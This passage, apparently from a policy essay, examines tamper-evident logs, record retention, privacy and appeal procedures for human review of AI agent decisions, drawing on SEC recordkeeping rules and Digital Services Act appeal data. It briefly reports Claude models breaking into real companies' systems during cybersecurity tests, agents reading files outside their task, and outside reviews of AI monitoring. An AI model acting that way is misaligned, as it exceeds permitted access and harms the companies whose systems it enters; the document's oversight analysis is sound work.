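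The best-known use of such trees is Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs for the certificates that browsers use to check a website's identity. *Auditable logs?* (Nordberg, 2014) cites it as a working example of the method. Website owners can search the logs for certificates they never requested. A dishonest keeper might still show one version of a log to the owner and another to everybody else, so outsiders need to compare the roots they received. For the same reason, the catering company's accountant and any regulator should receive the same code for the same evening.

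A plain hash chain would be enough for a company of this size, since an ordinary computer can recalculate a million hashes in seconds. A hash tree would mainly help with privacy, because a customer could confirm that a refusal was in the log using about 20 hashes, without seeing any other customer's entry.

None of these methods can show that an entry was true when written. If the reviewer had typed "deliveries checked" without checking, a hash chain would have preserved the false statement. The methods also cannot show that the log is complete, because an approval that nobody entered leaves no gap in the chain.

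### Control of the log

The people whose decisions are in the log should not control it. In the catering company, reviewers and their manager could be allowed to add and read entries, while somebody in finance administers the storage. The agent should have no direct access to the log. A separate program can record the agent's requests as they pass through it.

Sharif's proposed record format has an optional field that identifies the component that wrote each record. If the field is empty, readers are to assume that the agent wrote the record itself, which is a reason to trust the record less. The format can also include a timestamp from an independent service, which shows that the record existed by a certain time. This prevents anyone from writing a justification in May and passing it off as one from March.

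A full copy of the log held elsewhere, for example by the company's accountant, lets the company restore entries that have been deleted or altered, whereas a hash only reveals that something has changed. But every extra copy is another place from which customers' data can leak, so many organisations may prefer to send only the hashes outside each day and keep encrypted copies of the log in a second location they control.

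Comparing recorded decisions with their effects can reveal some omissions from the record. The company's evening check of refunds against bank records would find a payment with no entry, but not an unrecorded refusal, because a refusal moves no money. To find unrecorded refusals, somebody has to check that each customer request has a recorded decision.

### Unalterable storage and the SEC's alternative

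US financial regulators have had to choose between preventing changes to records and tracking those changes. For 25 years, Rule 17a-4 of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) required brokers who kept electronic records to store them in a form that nobody could rewrite or erase, known as "write once, read many" (WORM). In the SEC's *Statement on Final Rule Amendments to Electronic Recordkeeping Requirements*, its chair at the time, Gary Gensler, said that people born this century might not understand the old rule's references to burning CDs.

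The SEC amended the rule in October 2022. The SEC's *Amendments to Electronic Recordkeeping Requirements for Broker-Dealers* (2023) explains that a broker may now use either WORM or a system that allows changes, provided that system keeps a complete, time-stamped trail of every modification and deletion. The trail must identify the individual responsible, where there is one, and make it possible to re-create the original record.

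The audit-trail alternative lets many brokers rely on the business software they already use, which was one of the SEC's reasons for adopting it. A company that reviews AI agents would benefit similarly, because it could keep the record of a decision in the system where the reviewer made it. However, an administrator may be able to alter both a record and its trail. WORM storage protects better against this, but sometimes only slightly, because some WORM products are ordinary hard disks with software that refuses changes, and an insider with full access may be able to defeat them. A company could remove much of the difference by adding a hash chain to the audit trail and sending the latest hash outside the company.

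Neither option prevents a broker from storing a false record. The audit-trail requirement also leaves out drafts. It covers a broker's daily record of purchases and sales but not each update to that information during the day, according to WilmerHale's *SEC Adopts Amendments to Electronic Recordkeeping Requirements for Broker-Dealers* (2022). A company that copied this approach might discard a reviewer's provisional answer as a draft, and then could not tell whether the agent's recommendation had changed the reviewer's mind.

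The rule is more useful as a model for access. A broker must have either an executive officer or an outside firm promise in writing to give regulators the records. The officer can appoint up to two employees as substitutes. If regulators ask for a record and its audit trail, the broker must supply both in a reasonably usable electronic format. Other organisations could also decide in advance who will supply records and in what format, because the only person who knows how to open the archive may have left by the time a dispute arises.

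### Permanent records and privacy

Protecting records from deletion also makes it harder for a company to delete them for good reasons. Article 17 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets people ask an organisation to erase their personal data, for instance when it no longer needs the data. Exceptions include data needed for a legal claim, so the restaurant owner could not necessarily make the company erase a disputed refund. But the company would struggle to justify keeping photographs of the owner's kitchen for ever, or a message that mentions an employee's illness.

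Deleting an entry from a hash chain makes it impossible to recalculate the hashes after it. If the log holds only hashes of photographs and messages, as in Sharif's format, the company can delete the originals without affecting the chain. The format also allows the company to delete an entry itself by replacing its content with a "tombstone", which preserves the chain. A hash of the full content, calculated before the deletion, shows that the content once existed.

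Someone can still recover short or predictable content from its hash. If an entry consists of a ten-digit phone number, they can hash each of the ten billion possibilities until one matches, which takes a modern graphics card seconds. The usual remedy is to add a long random value to the content before hashing it, and to destroy that value together with the content. Sharif's definition of the content hash includes no such value.

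Deletion also has to reach every copy. *Vanish* (Geambasu, Kohno and colleagues) describes how online services copy and archive people's data, often without their knowledge. The company may well have the owner's photographs in last month's backups, or on write-once (WORM) storage, where nobody can erase them. It can prepare for this by encrypting the material for each case with a separate key. Destroying the key then makes every copy unreadable at once.

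This works only if nobody has copied the key. In 2009, *Vanish* proposed splitting each key into pieces and scattering them across a public network whose computers delete them after a few hours. A year later, Scott Wolchok and colleagues showed that an attacker could cheaply collect the pieces before they disappeared. A company that manages its own keys has a similar problem, because its ordinary backups may include them.

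Even when erasure works, it destroys evidence, because nobody can tell from the remaining hash that the door in the photographs was broken. It makes sense to keep such material until the time for appeals and likely legal claims has passed, then destroy it and keep the short record. The company would also have to control what reviewers enter as free text, because a reviewer who writes "customer says she is in hospital" in the reason box has put medical information into the part of the record meant to last longest.

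### Records about reviewers

The record also shows in detail how each reviewer works. A manager could use it to rank reviewers by speed, or to find out who keeps refusing refunds the manager wants paid. There seems to be little research on how such monitoring affects people who review AI systems, but reviewers who expect it have a reason to write down less or disagree less often.

Replacing names with codes helps a little. WilmerHale notes that the SEC's rule allows brokers to use unique identifiers for individuals in the audit trail, and the catering company records "reviewer 14" instead of a name. But in a team of four, anyone who knows the rota can probably work out who that is. Limiting how the record is used may protect reviewers better than hiding names. The company could let the manager see team totals, give the individual entries to the colleague who does random re-review, and require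 anyone looking up a particular reviewer to state a reason first.

Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that AI companies publicly record who owned each major decision, while an outside supervisor holds the names of those who challenged it beforehand. A junior employee could then object without facing retaliation later. This arrangement suits a decision to release a new model better than a decision about a 60-dollar refund, where publishing the reviewer's name would expose them to angry customers and the public would learn very little.

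### Outside inspection

An intact record is useful to people outside the organisation only if they can read it. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) argue in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* that it should be possible to trace every consequential action by an agent to a person, confirm that the action stayed within what that person delegated, and contest it afterwards. In their review of 89 sources, they found few documented systems that reliably allow all three.

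Different readers need different parts of the record. A customer needs the decision on their own case and the reasons. An auditor needs to move freely between cases, but may not need customers' names. For major decisions at AI companies, Rosenbacke and colleagues would give the supervisor the full record and the public a summary of who decided, whether anyone objected and what happened. Under their proposal, an organisation could classify a record's contents but could not hide that the record exists, and it would have to give a reason and a time limit for anything it withheld.

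Outsiders can reach a different conclusion when an organisation withholds evidence. Anthropic published a redacted version of its *Risk Report* (2026) in August and gave METR the internal version. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, tended to agree with the company that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. But after seeing examples missing from the public version, they thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. They were judging a whole monitoring system rather than single review decisions, but a customer who receives a selective summary of a case is in much the same position as a reader of the public report.

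Anthropic had the right to veto publication of that review or redact any part of it. Jurkovic and colleagues state that Anthropic made no redactions and that they changed none of their conclusions. Without such a statement, readers could not tell whether the review had been heavily edited.

The company has since given up the veto for a METR team with access similar to an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company prefers this to publishing everything because some of the information could help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), Anthropic can require redactions only within categories defined in advance, but it decides whether a passage falls into one of them. A company that interprets its own categories can stretch them, so having a neutral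 referee decide disputed passages would be an improvement.

METR's right to describe redactions is a partial safeguard. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, METR could disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether any finding depended significantly on the missing material. Readers still cannot check the redacted evidence, but they know which conclusions rest on it. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* contains a similar statement covering Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

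Limits on access can matter as much as redactions. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced in November that four outside groups would work inside the company. OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays to publication. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), one of the groups secured the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work. By early December, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) had reported Apollo's complaint that OpenAI had narrowed the pilot so far that it might reach no firm conclusion. Faisal's *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (2026) quotes Apollo's head of research as saying that OpenAI had reduced the scope to "one part of one model's training". OpenAI calls this a mischaracterisation. Because the dispute is public,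 readers of Apollo's eventual findings will know to ask how much access it had, whichever account is right.

An organisation that redacts a record could also publish a hash of the full version. If the full version came out later, anyone could confirm that nobody had changed it since. The hash would need to include a random value here too. Otherwise, if the only redaction were a single number, readers could try different numbers until the hash matched.

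Sometimes an organisation discovers gaps in its records only because it has to hand them over. In July 2026, Anthropic searched roughly 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and found three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real companies' systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that this search missed a set of transcripts, which staff found in August while assembling material for METR. Those transcripts contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude examine the 9.2 million that were flagged, and found no other incidents as serious.

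The catering company's accountant could look for missing entries by choosing refund requests from the customer mailbox instead of the log and asking for the recorded decision on each. If 1 percent of decisions had no entry, a random sample of 50 requests would have about a 40 percent chance of including at least one with a missing entry, and a sample of 300 would have a 95 percent chance.

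## Running an appeal

Gaps in the record cause the most trouble when someone appeals a decision. Suppose the catering company's agent proposes closing the account of a bakery that has claimed three refunds in a month. A reviewer approves, and the bakery objects that all three refunds were for mixers from the same faulty batch. The company needs the original file to answer fairly. It should also have written rules, before the first complaint arrives, on who may appeal, who decides and what a successful appeal changes.

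The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) contains detailed rules of this kind for online services, and the reports it requires now cover tens of millions of appeals.

### The Digital Services Act as a model

Suppose a video platform removes a cook's video and suspends the account. Article 17 of the DSA (Council of the EU, 2022) requires the platform to send the cook a statement of reasons no later than the day the restriction begins. The statement must cover the restriction and its duration, the facts the platform relied on, any use of automation, the rule it applied and why the video breaks that rule, and the options for contesting the decision. It must be specific enough for the cook to use those options.

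Article 20 then gives the cook at least six months to complain to the platform, electronically and free of charge. If the complaint contains sufficient grounds, the platform must reverse its decision without undue delay. Qualified staff must supervise complaint handling, and the platform may not decide complaints solely by automated means. The article doesn't specify how much a person has to do, so it is unclear whether an employee who quickly approves a batch of rejections drafted by software would meet the requirement.

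Under Article 21, the cook can also take the dispute to an independent body that a national regulator has certified. The body normally has 90 days to decide, or up to 180 in very complex cases. It charges the user little or nothing, and the platform pays its fees if the user wins. Its decisions do not bind the platform, but the user can go to court at any stage. Article 23 requires platforms to temporarily stop processing complaints from people who frequently submit manifestly unfounded ones, after warning them.

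Article 17 applies to hosting services in general, while the other three apply only to online platforms and exempt most small businesses. The catering company sells its own goods, so it would not have to follow these articles, but it could use them as a template. They suit its purposes better than court procedure because platforms mostly enforce rules they wrote themselves. According to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026), platforms made 99 percent of their moderation decisions in the first half of 2025 to enforce their own terms, not in response to reports of illegal content.

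### Who may appeal

The bakery should be able to appeal. The DSA gives the same right to people who reported a post and disagree with the platform's decision to leave it up. AI companies also make decisions that affect people other than the account holder. Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026) describes a lawsuit by a woman whose former partner allegedly used ChatGPT to harass her. According to her complaint, OpenAI's automated system deactivated his account in August 2025, a member of the safety team decided the next day that this was a mistake, and OpenAI took no action when she reported the abuse. OpenAI said it suspended the account in April 2026, when it first learned of the situation. A court ordered the suspension to continue until a hearing in May.

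If the complaint is accurate, the reviewer overrode the automated system, and the woman needed someone to reverse that decision. She probably couldn't have asked for this in August, because the account holder learns that his account has been restored but the people he threatens do not. A company can't tell strangers about every account it restores, but it can treat a later report of abuse as an appeal against the restoration and send it to a different reviewer.

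A right to appeal may not help third parties much. In *Report Appeals*, Automattic, the company behind WordPress.com, counts 161 appeals against decisions on earlier reports. The company classed 159 as invalid and rejected the other two. *Enforcement of the Digital Services Act (DSA)* (Arimont, 2026), a question to the European Commission from a member of the European Parliament, cites an investigation by the organisation HateAid into how large platforms handle reports. HateAid found that 24 percent of internal complaints about a negative decision succeeded in 2024 and only 7.2 percent in 2025.

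Colleagues need a right to appeal as well, since no customer would have contested the oven refund. The team that operates the agent may also notice reviewers refusing sound proposals, and it should be able to contest those refusals. Someone outside the team should decide these appeals, because the team has an interest in making the agent look reliable.

### Deadlines

The DSA's six-month appeal period starts on the day the platform informs the user, so a platform cannot use up the period by withholding the notice. The catering company could choose a shorter period for refunds, perhaps 60 days, provided it keeps the photographs and the saved screen at least that long. A colleague who finds an error should not face a deadline, although the company may decide that an old 60-dollar mistake is not worth correcting.

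The people deciding the appeal need a deadline too. In *Google AI Pro subscriber* (2026), a paying user of Google's AI programming tools complained that they had received no answer about seven days after appealing a suspension, although the stated response time was 24 to 72 hours. This is one customer's account, but any company can miss its target, and its rules should cover that case. The catering company could pass an overdue appeal to a senior reviewer and tell the customer it has done so.

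### What stays in force meanwhile

Articles 20 and 21 do not require a platform to lift a restriction while it considers a complaint. The wait may harm the bakery more than the decision itself, because the bakery cannot order supplies through a closed account.

Suppose three in ten appeals against account closures succeed. If an honest bakery loses 200 dollars for each day its account is closed, the expected cost of keeping accounts closed during an appeal is 0.3 × 200 = 60 dollars a day. If the company fully reopens the account, a dishonest customer might take 400 dollars a day in false refunds, for an expected cost of 0.7 × 400 = 280 dollars a day. If the company instead lets the customer place orders but withholds refunds until the appeal is over, a dishonest customer might cost it only 50 dollars a day. The expected cost is then 0.7 × 50 = 35 dollars a day, so partial reopening is the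 cheapest choice.

More generally, if *q* is the chance that the appeal succeeds, *L* the daily harm of leaving a wrong decision in force and *M* the daily harm of suspending a right one, the company should suspend the decision when *qL* is greater than (1 − *q*)*M*. The formula gives the customer's losses the same weight as the company's, which a company may be reluctant to do. It also omits harm that cannot be measured in money, so a company should not rely on it to justify reopening a suspected stalker's account.

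### Who decides, and with what information

The person deciding the appeal should not be the reviewer who made the first decision, or a manager who pressed for it. They also need enough information and authority to reach a different decision. *Arguing with AI* (Diakopoulos, 2026) cites research concluding that people who handle challenges to AI systems need access to the reasons behind an output and the power to act on those reasons.

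Diakopoulos also distinguishes an explanation, which describes how a system reached an output, from a justification, which defends the output by appeal to a rule or principle. The bakery might accept that it claimed three refunds but deny that three claims should count as fraud. Or it might say that one claim came from a different bakery with a similar name. An appeal form could ask whether the customer disputes the facts, the rule or both, because new documents can settle only a dispute about the facts.

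The next choice is whether the second reviewer judges the case afresh or defers to the first decision unless it was clearly wrong. This depends on whether the second reviewer is more likely to be right. Suppose the first reviewer was right in 80 of 100 appealed decisions. A second reviewer who has the same file, is equally reliable and makes independent mistakes would wrongly reverse 16 of the 80 right decisions and correctly reverse 16 of the 20 wrong ones. The company would change 32 decisions and still have 80 right ones.

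If the second reviewer has more time and new evidence from the customer, and is right 95 percent of the time, they would wrongly reverse 4 decisions and correctly reverse 19, leaving the company with 95 right decisions. Fresh judgment is therefore worthwhile when the company gives appeals more time or better information than the first review. Deference makes more sense when the first reviewer knew something the second cannot find out, such as what a customer said in an unrecorded phone call.

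Seeing the first decision may influence the second reviewer, but the reasons for it can also point to evidence they would otherwise miss. As with an agent's recommendation, the second reviewer could enter a provisional answer before reading the first reviewer's reasons. The first decision is hard to hide completely, because anyone who handles customer appeals knows that it went against the customer. The company could disguise which cases are appeals by mixing them with cases from its random re-review and removing the customer's complaint from the first screen, but this would also hide the new evidence until the second step.

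### Remedies and finality

A successful appeal should at least reverse the decision, and may also need to remove its side effects. In a case from Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report*, TikTok had suspended a Romanian user for hate speech. Appeals Centre Europe, a body certified under Article 21, disagreed and recommended restoring the post and deleting the "strike" on the user's account, which TikTok did. If TikTok had restored only the post, the strike might have counted towards another suspension. The bakery's record would also need correcting so that the agent does not cite the old closure when it next assesses a claim.

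An appeal can also lead to a partial reversal. Appeals Centre Europe also considered an artistic nude that Meta had removed from Facebook. It recommended restoring the photograph for adults only, and Meta did so about three months after the photographer's complaint. Restoring a post or an account does not make up for lost income. If the catering company's mistake cost the bakery a week's trade, reopening the account would not recover that money. The company should decide in advance whether it ever offers compensation.

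Appeals have to end at some point. Article 21 lets a platform refuse to engage with an outside body if a dispute about the same information, on the same grounds, has already been resolved. This stops users from taking the same complaint to one body after another, but they can still go to court. The catering company could similarly allow one appeal per decision, and another only if the customer produces evidence that was not available before. This rule should limit only the customer's right to another review, so that the company can still reopen its own decision whenever it finds a mistake.

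### What the platforms report

According to the European Commission, users appealed 165 million moderation decisions through platforms' internal systems between the DSA taking effect and February 2026, and the platforms reversed 30 percent of them, or almost 50 million.

In *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers*, Maynard compiled more detailed figures from the reports that very large platforms filed for the second half of 2025. Platforms that disclosed outcomes decided 45.3 million complaints and fully or partly reversed 39.1 percent of the original decisions.

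| Service | Share reversed | Complaints, July to December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| SHEIN | 93.5% | 0.51 million |
| Google Shopping | 90.3% | 2.26 million |
| Amazon | 67.1% | 0.43 million |
| TikTok | 46.2% | 15.41 million |
| Snapchat | 11.8% | 0.13 million |
| YouTube | 9.6% | 7.01 million |
| Google Search | Not disclosed | 17.82 million |

The increase from 30 to 39 percent does not necessarily mean that platforms made more mistakes or became more generous. The Commission's figure covers two years, and the European Commission's *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity on content moderation* (2026) explains that platforms reported in varying formats and categories until the round published in February 2026. Maynard warns that services defined a "complaint" differently even in that round. According to the European Commission's *How the Digital Services Act enhances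 transparency online*, most platforms published newer reports in August 2026.

Much of the variation probably comes from the kind of decision. Maynard suggests that shopping services restore many products after a second look. If a seller supplies a missing safety certificate, the reversal reflects new evidence, and the first decision may have been reasonable at the time. People also choose which decisions to appeal, so none of these percentages is the error rate for all the platform's decisions.

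TikTok's automated systems acted on 93.8 percent of the violating content in this period without human review (Social Media Today, 2026). In many of its appeals, the person handling the complaint was therefore probably the first human to judge the case. If that person disagreed with the original decision, they were overriding a machine rather than reversing a colleague, in the terms used here. TikTok's 46 percent is therefore weak evidence of how often one human reviewer would overturn another.

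### Appeals Centre Europe and missing records

Few users take their complaint to an outside body. Maynard counted 14,989 out-of-court disputes in the second half of 2025, or about one for every 3,000 internal complaints that platforms decided. Outside bodies decided 7,770 disputes, 85.5 percent of them against the platform. Maynard suggests that stronger cases may be more likely to get this far, or that platforms may be too lenient when they review their own decisions.

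The records of Appeals Centre Europe suggest another explanation. Between April 2025 and March 2026, the centre received more than 24,000 disputes, of which about 12,400 were within its scope and contained enough information. It made 10,285 decisions, taking 65 days on average. When it accepts a dispute, it asks the platform for the content. If the platform doesn't send it within 30 days, the centre may issue a *default decision* in the user's favour without judging who was right. It issued 7,378 of these, 72 percent of its decisions.

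| Subject of the dispute | Decisions | By default | After seeing the content | Overturned after seeing it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Content the platform removed | about 1,800 | about 1,200 | almost 600 | 52% |
| Content the platform left up | over 3,200 | about 1,100 | over 2,100 | 63% |
| Suspended accounts | about 5,300 | about 5,100 | under 150 | 35% |
| Total | 10,285 | 7,378 | 2,907 | 59% |

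The totals for accounts are estimates, obtained by subtracting the other categories, and include a few disputes about pages and groups.

When Appeals Centre Europe saw the content, it overturned 1,714 decisions and upheld 1,193, so platforms lost 59 percent of those cases. Counting default decisions as losses raises the figure to 88 percent, close to Maynard's 85.5 percent for all outside bodies. Maynard's data do not show how many of those 6,641 losses were defaults, but most may well have been. The Commission reported that outside bodies overturned 52 percent of closed cases in the first half of 2025. The rate jumped later, after Appeals Centre Europe decided in June 2025 to accept disputes about suspended accounts, nearly all of which end in default.

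The 59 percent figure is also a poor guide to suspensions. Most of the decisions behind it concern posts that platforms left up, many of them reported by organisations that campaign against hate speech. Appeals Centre Europe agreed with the platform in about two-thirds of the few account cases where it could examine the content.

Ruling against a party that withholds the evidence is reasonable, because otherwise a platform could avoid losing by never replying. The losing party must obey a default judgment in an ordinary court, but a decision under Article 21 is only advice, as the researcher Paddy Leerssen explained to Tech Policy Press (2025). A suspended user who wins by default therefore receives a letter saying they won, often without a restored account or a finding that the suspension was wrong. Appeals Centre Europe hears every week from users who are frustrated by this.

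The reasons for the missing records are in dispute. Meta supplied the content in fewer than 100 of more than 4,600 account cases. Appeals Centre Europe says platforms sometimes report that they cannot find the post that led to a suspension, or send the user's profile bio instead. *YouTube, platforms not cooperating enough on EU content disputes* (2025) reports YouTube's statement that Appeals Centre Europe lacked the privacy safeguards needed to receive users' data. The two have since agreed on terms for sharing data, and YouTube has begun to send content.

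Appeals Centre Europe has interests of its own. It started with a grant from the trust that runs Meta's Oversight Board, and under Article 21 platforms pay the fees when users win. The law forbids linking its members' pay to the outcome of a dispute, but the organisation still benefits from attracting complaints. Its published breakdown at least lets readers separate real disagreements from defaults, a distinction that a single overturn rate would hide.

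An appeal may change nothing even when the appeal body rules on its merits. Appeals Centre Europe sent platforms more than 1,000 decisions in disputes brought by three civil society organisations and knows of only a handful that platforms carried out. Platforms must report the share of such decisions they implement, but Appeals Centre Europe says it still does not receive consistent information on implementation.

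When a disputed post is still online and the platform sends nothing, Appeals Centre Europe can sometimes open the user's link and judge the post directly. This partly makes up for the missing record and helps explain why only about a third of decisions in these disputes are defaults. The catering company could similarly attach the reviewer's saved screen to the notice it sends the bakery, after removing anything about other customers. The bakery would then have a copy if the company later lost the file. For account closures that depend on fraud detection, the company might have to leave out some details so that fraudsters don't learn how to avoid being caught.

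### Suspended AI accounts and mass errors

People who lose access to an AI service often have weaker rights than the DSA gives platform users. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* (2026) says that the company "may notify" a user of an enforcement action and the reasons for it, and "may reassess" the decision on appeal. The company promises to reverse the action if the appeal succeeds, but it sets no deadline for replying and does not promise that a person will decide.

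In August 2026, the Commission designated ChatGPT a very large search engine under the DSA, which brings additional duties from January 2027 (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026, *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*). These duties include risk assessments and independent audits. The designation does not by itself give suspended ChatGPT users the rights in Articles 20 and 21, which apply to online platforms.

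OpenAI's incorrect suspension of users in June 2026 shows why a company also needs a way to correct many decisions at once. According to *Some users may experience issues accessing OpenAI accounts* (2026), a record by the outage tracker Pulsetic, the incident occurred on 5 June and lasted 2 hours and 42 minutes. By the end, OpenAI had restored the users it had wrongly suspended and emailed them. When rvarella asked about the fault on the company's forum, in *Account Deactivated*, OpenAI's support staff confirmed it and told anyone still locked out to open a support ticket. The company does not appear to have published the number of accounts affected.

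In a separate, undated notice on its status page, OpenAI also reported incorrect suspensions and said staff were repairing subscriptions and credits. In *Pro account incorrectly deactivated in the June 25 incident*, a user quotes the same wording and attributes it to an incident on 25 June, so there may have been a second incident.

In *Banned for no reason, terrible support*, the user Madbaron (2026) wrote that OpenAI's correction restored people who had waited but left out those who had appealed quickly and lost. In a support email quoted in the post, OpenAI said it could not override or re-review a final appeal decision. But a member of OpenAI's staff replied that OpenAI had banned this account a day before the mass suspension, and that a specialised team had reviewed the case manually. This single, disputed report does not establish that OpenAI excluded people who had lost appeals.

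The possibility that appealing leaves customers worse off is still worth guarding against. Suppose version 3.3 of the catering agent misreads delivery dates, so valid refund claims look late. Reviewers refuse 400 claims in a week, and 30 customers appeal. If the people handling appeals see the same false dates, they may reject all 30. Those customers would be worse off for having appealed promptly if the company later corrected only the decisions that were not yet final.

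Individual appeals would also be slow. At 15 minutes each, 400 appeals would take 100 hours, and customers who never appealed would get nothing. The company could instead search its records for every decision that relied on version 3.3, including those already upheld on appeal. It could reverse the refusals that depended only on the date and send those that also had another reason to a reviewer. It should then send customers a notice explaining the correction and whether they need to do anything.

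The difficult cases are near the start and end of the period searched. A company that restores every account it suspended between two times will readmit some people it was right to suspend, and may miss people suspended by mistake if the fault began earlier than anyone thought. The catering company could look for missed cases by checking 50 refusals from the day before version 3.3 went live and 50 from the day after it was removed. If several contained the same false dates, the company would have to search a longer period.

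In a forum post also called *Account Deactivated*, a user described a final reply from OpenAI that upheld a "warning", although the account had been fully deactivated. If this description is accurate, a reader could not tell from the reply whether anyone had reviewed the deactivation. Repeating the case number, the decision and its current effect in the reply would make such mix-ups easier to spot.

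### Cost, abuse, delay and unequal use

Appeals take staff time. If customers or colleagues contest 2 percent of the catering company's 10,000 monthly decisions, and each appeal takes 15 minutes, the company needs 50 hours a month, about 8 percent of its four reviewers' time. At TikTok's scale, even five minutes for each of 15.4 million complaints would take almost 1.3 million hours in half a year. Software can reduce this time by collecting the documents and grouping similar cases, which Article 20 allows. Letting the model that proposed a decision also recommend the answer to the appeal would be risky, because it may repeat its mistake. Appeals also make up for some of the time they take, because 20 successful appeals about the same misread date would lead the company to a fault that affects many more customers.

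Some people will appeal everything. Before suspending them, a platform has to consider, under Article 23, the number of unfounded complaints, their share of everything the person submitted, their gravity and, where possible, the person's intention. The share matters because a trader whose products keep triggering a faulty filter may file 50 complaints and be right each time. Maynard found that platforms imposed 1.65 million suspensions for manifestly unfounded complaints in the second half of 2025. YouTube imposed 1.52 million of them, which is roughly 8,000 a day and more than one for every five complaints it decided. At that rate, it is hard to believe that anyone looked closely at each person's circumstances. A small company could allow each customer a fixed number of failed appeals a year, as some sports do with challenges to referees, and would rarely need to suspend anyone.

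An average wait of 65 days may be tolerable in a dispute over a photograph, but it is far too long for a restaurant without an oven. Arimont reports that, according to HateAid, some proceedings remained undecided after 90 or even 180 days. Abolishing appeals would not help these people, because the wrong decision would stand. A company can reduce the harm by sorting appeals by what the customer loses each day and by partly suspending decisions during the appeal. It should also tell customers when a quick answer is impossible, so that a restaurant can rent an oven.

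Unequal use of appeals is harder to solve. People with time, confidence and the right language are more likely to appeal, and those who gave up may have had equally good cases. Appeals Centre Europe accepts forms in seven languages. It received the most disputes per person from Belgium, Lithuania, Cyprus, Malta and Slovakia, probably as much because of who had heard of it as because of where platforms made mistakes. Some people cannot find any way to appeal. According to MyJoyOnline, over 500 people contacted the BBC in 2025 about Facebook and Instagram bans, complaining that they could not appeal or speak to anyone.

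Including a link to the appeal form in every notice would help, as would letting someone else fill it in on the appellant's behalf. Diakopoulos notes that groups can often gather more information and sustain a challenge for longer than individuals. An association of small restaurants might notice that the agent keeps refusing claims from customers who write in Vietnamese, a pattern no single restaurant could see. But groups have their own priorities and will tend to find the errors they are looking for, so the company also needs to re-review decisions at random, even if the appeal process works well.

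### Decisions nobody knows to appeal

The DSA's appeal process starts when a person receives notice of a decision, but in much of the internal review of AI systems nobody receives one. A reviewer may dismiss an alert about an agent that read files outside its task, approve a change the agent made to a company's software, or sign off a new version of a model. The people whose data the agent read, or who will use the software, usually never learn about the decision. Diakopoulos's idealised account of a challenge begins with somebody discovering a harmful decision, so in these cases the process would fail at the first step.

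Sometimes the organisation can tell people about a decision they would not otherwise know about. If a reviewer decides that an agent's access to a customer's file was harmless, the organisation could tell the customer what happened and how to object. This would be impractical for hundreds of dismissed alerts a day, most of them trivial, and for a release there may be no identifiable person to tell.

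In those cases a colleague has to appeal on behalf of the people affected. The company could give somebody outside the review team access to dismissed alerts and release approvals, with the right to demand a second decision. That person should have a few days to object before a new version is released, because a later appeal may not come in time to prevent harm. Nobody can read every file, so the colleague could read a sample drawn mostly at random, with a few places reserved for cases that other employees ask them to examine.

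## What overturn rates reveal about errors

An overturn rate is easier to obtain than the results of a random sample, because an organisation that handles appeals already has the data. The rates that large services reported under the Digital Services Act ranged from under 10 percent at YouTube to over 90 percent at SHEIN, but they do not show which service made more mistakes.

### The formula

An overturn rate is the number of successful appeals divided by the number of decided appeals, and it counts successful appeals whether the original decision was wrong or right. The rate depends partly on how many decisions were wrong, but also on who appeals and how accurate the second decision is.

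Let *w* be the share of decisions that are wrong. People appeal a share *a* of the wrong decisions and a share *b* of the right ones. An appeal succeeds with probability *t* if the decision was wrong and *f* if it was right. Then:

overturn rate = [*w a t* + (1 − *w*) *b f*] / [*w a* + (1 − *w*) *b*]

Suppose that appeals at the catering company overturn 80 percent of the contested decisions that were wrong and 10 percent of those that were right. The table compares two months with 10,000 decisions each.

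| | January | June |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong decisions | 500 (5%) | 200 (2%) |
| Appeals against wrong decisions | 100 (20% of 500) | 100 (50% of 200) |
| Appeals against right decisions | 190 (2% of 9,500) | 196 (2% of 9,800) |
| Successful appeals | 80 + 19 = 99 | 80 + 19.6 = 99.6 |
| Overturn rate | 99/290, about 34% | 99.6/296, about 34% |

The reviewers made two and a half times as many mistakes in January as in June, yet the overturn rate was the same. Customers contested only a fifth of the mistakes in January but half of them in June, perhaps because the company had started linking to the appeal form in its notices.

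A better appeal process might not change the rate either. If January's appeals had overturned 95 percent of the contested wrong decisions and 2 percent of the contested right ones, the company would have reversed about 99 of the 290, again 34 percent.

If a company knows how often appeals overturn wrong decisions (*t*) and right ones (*f*), it can calculate the share of contested decisions that were wrong as (overturn rate − *f*)/(*t* − *f*). For January, that share is (0.341 − 0.1)/(0.8 − 0.1), or about 34.5 percent, which matches the 100 wrong decisions among 290 appeals. To estimate the share of all decisions that were wrong, the company would also need to know how often people contest wrong and right decisions, and it cannot learn this from appeals alone.

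### Refused medical care

US health insurance offers a rare chance to compare an overturn rate with an error rate. In Medicare Advantage, private insurers provide the government's health coverage for older and disabled people. According to the HHS Office of Inspector General's *Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns* (2022), insurers overturned about 75 percent of the refusals that patients and doctors appealed between 2014 and 2016. The inspectors then drew a random sample of refusals that 15 large insurers issued in one week of June 2019. Only 13 percent of the refusals to authorise treatment in advance, and 18 percent of the refusals to pay for treatment already given, were for requests that met the rules.

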